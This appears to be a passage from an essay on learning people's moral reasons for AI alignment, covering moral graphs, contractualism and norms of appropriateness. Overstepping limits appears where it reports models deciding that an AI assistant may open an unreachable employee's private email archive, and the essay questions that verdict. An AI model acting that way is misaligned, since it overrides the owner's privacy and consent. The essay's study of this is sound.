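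*Morality is Contextual* (2025) addresses context more directly, presenting a system that learns from human judgments how much weight to give particular features of a situation. The learned weights were crucial for predicting judgments of new cases. For some actions, however, features the researchers chose by hand worked better than those a language model extracted from the text. Nobody has hand-picked features for every real-life situation, so such a system still needs some other way to identify features that might matter.

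### The reasons that are already in the text

Much of this applies less to language models, which never learn from verdicts alone. By the time developers collect any verdicts, a model has already learned from enormous amounts of text in which people make excuses, complain about their wages and argue over what they owe each other. Heylighen thinks language models implicitly absorb human values from such text, even though nobody could have programmed those values explicitly.

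*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers used base models, which have learned from text but haven't been trained further to act as chatbots. An algorithm searched for moral labels that were consistent with one another, without using any human labels. On two collections of moral judgments, including ETHICS, this method outperformed every base model and chatbot it was compared with. Training a model on these labels also worked at least as well as training it on labels from people. Text evidently teaches a model a lot about which acts people condemn, but these tests only score verdicts, so they can't show whether the model has learned why people condemn those acts.

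What a model has learned from text could matter most where verdicts can't distinguish between hypotheses. The child in Nichols's nursery started with some idea of how plausible each rule was, and the scoldings then shifted the odds. Suppose a model has read so many remarks about the glory of soldiers that it initially treats unhonoured danger as four times as likely as danger to explain people's views about pay. The comparison between miners and clerks fits both hypotheses equally well, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Before seeing any verdicts about soldiers, the model would already lean the right way, putting the probability that a person favours miners over soldiers at 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.68.

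The Deep Value Benchmark can be read as measuring these starting odds in actual models. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this reading when they describe it as a test of the biases that models have picked up from their training data. All nine models had learned from vast amounts of text, yet they still leaned towards formality or informality and away from justice or avoiding harm. They did well once someone told them which values were involved, so the text had taught them what the values meant but not to look for values first. Newer models may do better, but exposure to reasons clearly didn't guarantee it.

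Text is also an uneven record of people's reasons. People write at length about considerations on which they disagree, but have little need to write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Boudon thought that many shared moral feelings rest on such unspoken premises. Some of the reasons people do write down had nothing to do with their verdicts. The Swedes who defended the opposite of their own survey answers argued fluently, and a model trained on a transcript could not detect that the survey had been altered to reverse those answers.

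A learner could make up for some of this if people also accurately explained why they made each choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that with standard methods, adding more preferences without reasons soon stopped helping and only strengthened the model's reliance on misleading features. A method that also used stated reasons kept improving with more preferences.

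## Should an AI system follow people's moral feelings or the reasons behind them?

Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that handles her messages. On Tuesday evening she is furious with Ben because she thinks he stayed home to watch football instead of coming to see her, and she tells the assistant to turn down anything he suggests. On Wednesday a nurse writes that Ben crashed his car on the way to Ana's the evening before and would like her to visit. An assistant that had learned only that Ana is angry would decline the visit, but one that had also learned why would recognize that the nurse's message removes her reason for being angry.

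Knowing people's reasons also helps an AI system handle situations nobody has judged yet. As de Font-Reaulx points out, Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands he will like by comparing him with other listeners. The same technique works badly for choices that depend on a person's particular circumstances, and it doesn't work at all for events without precedent. More capable AI systems could bring about more such events.

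*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that a record of people's preferences leaves out the reasons behind their disagreements. One group may rank free speech above the removal of harmful posts because it is thinking of democratic debate, while another ranks them the other way round because it is thinking of human dignity. Each can answer the other's argument, but a record of their preferences makes this look like a difference in taste. Such a record also can't distinguish the rejection of slavery from a change of fashion.

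### Working out one value from another

De Font-Reaulx thinks human values have a structure that researchers miss when they treat them as a long, disorderly list. People value many things as means to others, so a system that knows some of a person's values and beliefs can work out more of that person's values. Suppose it sees Miriam get a flu shot. If she believes the shot prevents flu, the system can infer that she wants to avoid flu. It can then predict that she would like a coughing colleague to stay home, even though it has never seen her react to one.

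His formula for the value that a person places on an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

where r(o) is the value of the outcome for its own sake and each Impact term is the difference it makes to some further outcome x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

The first bracket is the expected value if o happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't. ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs, accurate or not.

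Suppose that flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. She thinks the shot would cut her risk of flu from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. This would raise her expected value from −20 to −5, so the shot's impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If a sore arm is worth −2, the shot is worth 13 to her. If she were already immune, its impact would be 0 and its total value −2, so she wouldn't get the shot.

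Now suppose Miriam wrongly believes the shot would *raise* her risk to 30 per cent. The impact becomes −30 − (−20) = −10, and she refuses the shot although she dislikes flu as much as before. A system given only her refusal might infer that she doesn't mind getting ill. De Font-Reaulx makes a similar criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what a person finds rewarding from what she does. If Miriam gets the shot, such a method may infer that she enjoys being vaccinated, and it will learn nothing about her attitude to flu.

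The probabilities also have to be about what an action would cause. If only nurses on a flu ward got the shot, learning that Miriam had been vaccinated would be evidence that she worked there and was more likely to catch flu, but that is no reason for her to avoid the shot. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks what Miriam thinks would happen if someone intervened to vaccinate her and changed nothing else about her situation.

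He offers no experiment. He cites neuroscientific evidence that brains calculate expected value, but this doesn't show that a system could recover the calculation from the outside. Miriam may have got the shot to protect her grandmother or because her employer insisted, and each explanation predicts something different about the colleague. Some values also outlast the beliefs that produced them. The boy who learned not to shove people may still hate the thought of shoving when it would save a friend, and a system that reasoned only from his aims would predict that he would feel fine about it.

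Moral reasons are even harder to fit into the formula. If a broken promise matters to Ana for its own sake, it belongs in r(o). The formula takes r(o) as given, so the system would probably have to learn about it from Ana.

### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect people's reasons by interviewing them. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing, and that matter to her beyond making the choice. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for one that is open that day and is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the quiet counts as a value, because it concerns what she cares about in the friendship.

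Their method is called moral graph elicitation. They tried it on 500 Americans who were representative of the country in age, sex and politics. It works like this:

1. Each participant picks a difficult request that someone might make to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and a third from someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 used.
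2. GPT-4 asks the participant what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If she replies with a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing the slogan protects, when she has acted on it herself, or whom she admires for doing so.
3. GPT-4 writes her answers up as a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which she can edit.
4. She reads three stories, also by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one participant's value to another's. She says whether the person in each story became wiser.
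5. If most participants who judge a move call it a gain in wisdom, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context in which it applies.

In this method, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context. This can happen because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one or balances it against something else. This definition is close to Boudon's cognitive equilibrium principle, that people keep a belief as long as they see no better set of reasons for a different one.

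The result is a network of values, which the researchers call a moral graph. They rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. If participants judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also gets some credit for A's advantage over B. A simple count of votes would credit D only for beating A.

The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the median participant took 15 minutes. Of the participants, 97 per cent ended up with a values card, including some who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value's position between one that others thought wiser and one that others thought less wise, and 89 per cent called it fair. Participants rated the process more favourably than similar samples rated a rival process, in which people vote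 on one another's statements about how an AI system should behave.

People's values also seemed to carry over to new cases. When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to a request, they picked values others had given for that request 38.2 per cent of the time and values given for a different request 38.3 per cent of the time.

The researchers hoped that the method would bring out the values of people with relevant experience without anyone having to decide in advance who the experts were. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of them, or about 13. As more participants took part, this value rose in the PageRank results but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value and one request.

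The method's main weakness is that the researchers instructed GPT-4 to write stories in which moving from one value to another looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and his coauthors acknowledge this risk. They could measure it by giving half the participants a story in which the same person moves from the second value to the first. If a majority called that a gain in wisdom too, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's writing more than people's values.

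The cards also may not contain the reasons behind people's moral feelings. A participant who says "Abortion is murder" may end up with a card about helping the girl find older people she trusts. The participant may sincerely endorse that as advice for a chatbot. But if she condemns abortion because she thinks it kills someone, her reason concerns the fetus, which the card doesn't mention. Participants agree partly because they are asked how to talk to the girl, which is an easier question than whether abortion is wrong.

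Klingefjord and his coauthors suggest identifying the context at each point in a conversation, looking up the highest-ranked value for that context, and rewarding answers that fit that value. They did not train a model on the graph.

### Rules, reasons and the structure of a text

Developers already give language models written guidance. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a document of principles, and developers train it on the revisions. The model then judges further answers by the same document, and developers use those judgments to train a reward model. Deliberative Alignment, a later method, trains a model to reason about the developer's policies before it replies.

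*Full-Stack Alignment* calls this kind of guidance "values-as-text" and counts OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, as an example. It objects that plain text doesn't settle how principles apply or how they fit together. Suppose a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, and the model's principles include being helpful. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. If developers then add "but be safe", they can't predict how the new principle will combine with the old one.

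An obvious remedy is to write down the reason for each principle. If the document explained that teachers use exams to find out what students understand, the model would have a reason to explain the ideas without giving the answers. It could also tell that helping a student practice on last year's exam is harmless, even though a bare rule against answering exam questions would forbid it. *Full-Stack Alignment* would still class this as unstructured text, but courts have long applied written law by considering its purpose, and a language model might learn to do something similar.

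As an alternative, *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which build in some account of what a value is without specifying which values people should have. It compares them to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. A thick model might count something as a value only if people see it as part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth" for someone who wants money only for what it buys. It might also require that a norm has a real use in some community, or that a new value corrects a mistake in an old one. The paper's main worked example is the moral graph, but it shares authors with the moral graph paper, so it is not independent support for that work. It also describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

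Experiments are needed to settle whether a model does better with structured values, explained rules or bare rules. A fair test would be to train copies of one model on the same rules, include the reasons for only some of the copies, and then give them all cases in which following the rule defeats its purpose. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, mention evidence that the kind of reasoning used in Deliberative Alignment makes models more helpful and less harmful but takes more computation. Deliberative Alignment doesn't answer the question, though, because a model can reason at length about a rule without knowing why anyone made it.

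### What would everyone agree to?

Levine and her coauthors propose a theory of the reasons behind moral rules, which they call resource-rational contractualism. Contractualists hold that people with different values should live by terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. Real negotiation is slow, and perfect negotiators don't exist, so people use shortcuts: they imagine what the others would accept, ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, or just follow a rule. On this view, a rule is a stored answer to an earlier bargaining problem. The theory is called "resource-rational" because a sensible person puts in more effort only when a better answer is worth it.

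Their example is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. A system that knew only the rule would stop the music at a New Year's Eve party even if everyone within earshot had been invited and was happy for it to go on late. If it understood the rule as a rough guide to what neighbours would agree to, it could make an exception.

In the mathematical version, each person i gains Δuᵢ from an arrangement compared with not cooperating. The mutual benefit is the product of everyone's gains, and a system should choose the method of deciding, m, that maximises

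E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C(m)]

where E stands for the expected value and C(m) is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements from which everybody benefits. If two neighbours gain 9 and 1, the product is 9, but if they gain 6 and 4, it is 24. The formula makes sense only for arrangements in which nobody loses, since two losses would also multiply to a positive number.

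Suppose a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace one flower in his absent neighbour's garden with a plastic one. If Hank follows the rule against touching other people's property, he refuses and nobody gains. Suppose instead that he imagines negotiating with the neighbour, which takes 2 units of effort, and then accepts and shares the money, with gains of 6 and 4. Multiplying the gains and subtracting the effort gives a net benefit of 22. If the stranger offers ten cents to have concrete poured down the neighbour's drains, no negotiation could help, so Hank should follow the rule without imagining one. The offers come from the researchers' stories, but the figures for gains and effort are invented here.

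Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could choose between the two methods. With help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, they wrote 240 stories in which an AI agent might break a rule. Breaking it would do serious harm for a small benefit in the 120 easy stories, but would do little harm and benefit everyone in the 120 hard ones. In one hard story, an AI project assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, an employee who is travelling and can't be reached. Without the email, the team will lose a bonus of 1.2 million dollars and Chloe may lose her job security. The researchers gave four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) one of four instructions: just answer, apply a rule, simulate a negotiation, or first decide whether a rule or a negotiation suits the case.

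All four instructions led to nearly perfect scores on the easy stories. On the hard ones, models that applied rules did badly, while models that simulated negotiations were almost always right but wrote the most. Models that chose their own method fell between these two in both accuracy and length.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers decided which answers were correct by asking what would benefit everyone. They also instructed models simulating a negotiation to seek what would benefit everyone and to ignore other ideas about morality. In every hard story, the correct answer was to break the rule, so a model that broke rules whenever the stakes were high and the harm was small would have scored perfectly without considering anyone's consent. The experiment does show that these models, since overtaken by newer ones, could follow the method when told to.

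Chloe's case also shows how much the answer depends on which shortcut a system uses. The instructions told models to assume that their decision need not set a precedent. But if every AI assistant were free to open private archives whenever it judged the owner would agree, nobody would have a private archive. Universalization, which Levine has studied in people and includes among the shortcuts, would therefore count against opening it. The assistant is also imagining Chloe's consent on behalf of the people who want her email. She might have agreed, but people often care about being asked even when they would have said yes.

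Boudon could agree that moral reasons are ones other people could accept, but he would probably object to treating them all as mutual benefit. The London draper who thinks a miner deserves more money has no bargain with the miner. Levine and colleagues allow for other versions of contractualism, including one based on principles nobody could reasonably reject. That version would fit the draper's judgment better, though it is much harder to express as a formula.

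### Norms that don't depend on argument

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies contain deep disagreements that "cannot be argued away", and that they hold together through courts, customs and other ways of managing conflict. They think the search for shared reasons starts from a mistaken assumption, common in AI research, that moral disagreements come from misunderstanding and would disappear if everyone knew more and thought more clearly.

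Leibo and colleagues theorise that people know how to behave mainly because they have learned what is appropriate in each setting. In their theory, a norm exists where strangers consistently express approval of one kind of behaviour or disapproval of its alternative. These expressions, which they call sanctions, can be as mild as a funny look. Each sanction teaches onlookers to follow the norm and to sanction others, so an established norm tends to persist, and newcomers learn it without anyone having to justify it.

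Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, from implicit ones, for which a community has no standard wording. One study found that Japanese people sat farther apart in conversation than Americans, who sat farther apart than Venezuelans. Few of them could have stated the right distance. Leibo and colleagues think that people apply implicit norms "via recognition not reasoning". In their view, moral dumbfounding also involves an implicit norm. People who condemn Julie and Mark are following one, but they also accept a conflicting explicit norm that permits any act that is neither harmful nor unfair.

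If this is right, an AI system that accepted only norms supported by good arguments would behave oddly. For example, it might stand too close to people in Tokyo because nobody could prove that it should keep more distance. Leibo and colleagues prefer many systems, each adapted to a particular community, since a joke that is fine from a comedy writer's assistant may be inappropriate in a kindergarten. They also doubt that argument could provide a neutral standard, because communities differ about which arguments they accept.

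But people can have a reason to keep to a particular distance even if they have no reason for choosing it over another. In Tokyo, sitting closer than people expect makes them uncomfortable, and almost anyone would accept that as a reason not to do it. A learner that knows this reason can lean in to hear someone who has lost her voice, which a learner that knows only the usual distance can't do. Similarly, people can't state an exact rule for tipping, but they know that the right amount depends on the service and the kind of restaurant, and they would say so if asked.

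Sanctions can also follow reasons. Leibo and colleagues describe research among the Turkana, herders in Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. When a warrior failed to help in battle, people were more willing to criticise him or refuse to lend him an animal if he was a coward than if he was unskilled. Both kinds of warrior let the raiding party down, so the Turkana apparently treated lack of skill as an excuse, much as Ana would treat the crash.

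Leibo and colleagues also admit that what a community finds appropriate may be terrible, and they give slavery as an example. A system that learned from the sanctions in Huckleberry Finn's town would have told Miss Watson where to find Jim. Their theory explains well why people conform, and it gives a strong reason not to impose one group's morality on everyone. But it doesn't show how to tell which norms are worth keeping. People have to exchange reasons to work that out, even if some remain unconvinced.

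### Explanations that don't match the cause

A system that learns from explanations will learn the wrong thing if the explanations are false, and the experiment with switched survey answers showed that even sincere ones can be. The same problem arises when an AI system explains its own moral verdicts. In the example that Levine and colleagues print in full, DeepSeek R1 decides whether the assistant may open Chloe's archive. With no guidance, it answers no. When told to apply rules, it answers no again and explains that the rule about private messages has no exception for urgency. When told to simulate a negotiation, it answers yes and explains that Chloe would probably consent because her own job is at stake. Each explanation is clear and relevant, but someone who read only the last one might think that Chloe's likely consent had decided the verdict, even though the same model reached the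 opposite verdict on the same facts when instructed differently.

The explanation may still be accurate in a narrower sense, since the model could have considered Chloe's consent once it was told to negotiate. To test this, the researchers could have added to the story that Chloe had refused a similar request last month. If the model still said yes, her consent had probably not mattered much to its answer. Comparing the easy and hard stories doesn't isolate the effect of consent, because the stories also differ in the harm, the benefit and who receives the benefit. Levine and colleagues say more work is needed to establish that the extra reasoning caused the better answers.

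Most of the small models in Liga and colleagues' experiment could name the standard at stake but barely relied on it for their verdicts, which gives some reason to doubt models' explanations. The experiment didn't test explanations written out in full by large models, but it suggests that developers should treat a model's explanation, like Ana's, as a hypothesis to test by changing the facts.

### When the feeling rests on a false belief

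Learning reasons matters most when the reasons are mistaken. De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a man who smokes only because he wrongly believes that it will hardly affect his health. He leaves open whether an AI system should help the man get cigarettes, but his formula makes the question more precise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that smoking is worth 5 to the man for its own sake and a serious illness is worth −100. If he thinks smoking adds 1 percentage point to his risk of illness, its total value to him is 5 − 1 = 4. If it really adds 15 points, the total is 5 − 15 = −10.

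A second man knows the risk, but smoking is worth 20 to him, so its total value is 20 − 15 = 5. Both men ask for cigarettes. A system that learned only from their requests would treat them alike, and so would one that assumed nobody who understood the risk would smoke. Only a system that separates what the men believe from what they care about can predict that information about the risk would change the first man's mind but not the second's.

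An AI system could follow what a person feels now, follow what they would feel if informed, or ask them. Each option can be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own good.

Following the person's present feeling is the most respectful option for the second smoker, but for Ana it would mean turning down the hospital visit. She would be right to complain later that the assistant had acted on an instruction it knew rested on a lie. Following her feeling could also become paternalistic if the assistant kept the nurse's message from her to avoid upsetting her further. And feelings change during the day, so an assistant that obeys Ana's anger at nine in the evening but ignores her calmer mood at breakfast has chosen between them for her.

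Following the informed feeling would get Ana to the hospital. Adam Smith's impartial spectator is an early version of this standard, although the spectator also has to be disinterested. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious version in 2004. He suggested that a powerful AI system should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Leibo and colleagues object that this assumes people would end up agreeing. Klingefjord and colleagues object that nobody could inspect the system's guess about what people would want, whereas anyone can inspect a moral graph and trace a value back to the people who gave it.

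Even for one person, somebody has to decide what counts as being informed. *Full-Stack Alignment* notes that economists who try to correct people's preferences for ignorance and bias have to use their own judgment, because a list of preferences doesn't define "full information". The smoker should presumably know how much smoking raises his risk, but it is less clear whether he should also watch an hour of film from a cancer ward. The film might put him off smoking even if he learned nothing from it, and a developer who disliked smoking might be tempted to count it as information. The system could also be wrong about the facts. If the nurse's message were a hoax, the assistant would have replaced Ana's false belief with its own.

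The assistant could avoid much of this by showing Ana the message and asking whether she still wants to refuse. If she believes the message, her anger will probably fade without anyone having overruled her, and if she doesn't, she may know something about Ben that the assistant doesn't. Asking also takes very little effort here, whereas nobody could reach Chloe.

But questions can steer people too. An assistant that asks "Ben is badly hurt. Do you really want to ignore him?" reveals the answer it expects. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what users want from the system's suggestions that they accepted. An assistant that asks the second smoker whether he is sure every time he orders cigarettes is nagging him rather than consulting him.

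So the assistant should usually tell people the fact that their feeling seems to depend on, give its source, and let them respond. It should act on its prediction of their response only if they can't answer in time and waiting would do more harm than a mistake. In that case it should choose something they can undo. If the nurse needed a reply within the hour and Ana was asleep, "she hasn't seen this yet" would be better than a yes or a no.

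The policy needs a limit when other people are affected. If Ana asked the assistant to tell all their friends that Ben had abandoned her for a football match, her right to run her own life wouldn't be enough to justify sending the message, because the accusation would be false and would hurt Ben. Refusing would protect Ben, not Ana, so it wouldn't be paternalistic.

Ana may also read the message, believe it and stay angry. Her anger may be a habit that the new information hasn't yet changed, or she may have had another reason all along, such as the three times Ben let her down last year. An assistant that had learned only her stated reason would conclude that she had forgiven him and might accept his next invitation on her behalf. It would do better to keep separate records of Ana's feelings, her judgments and the reasons she has given for either, and to ask her when they conflict.
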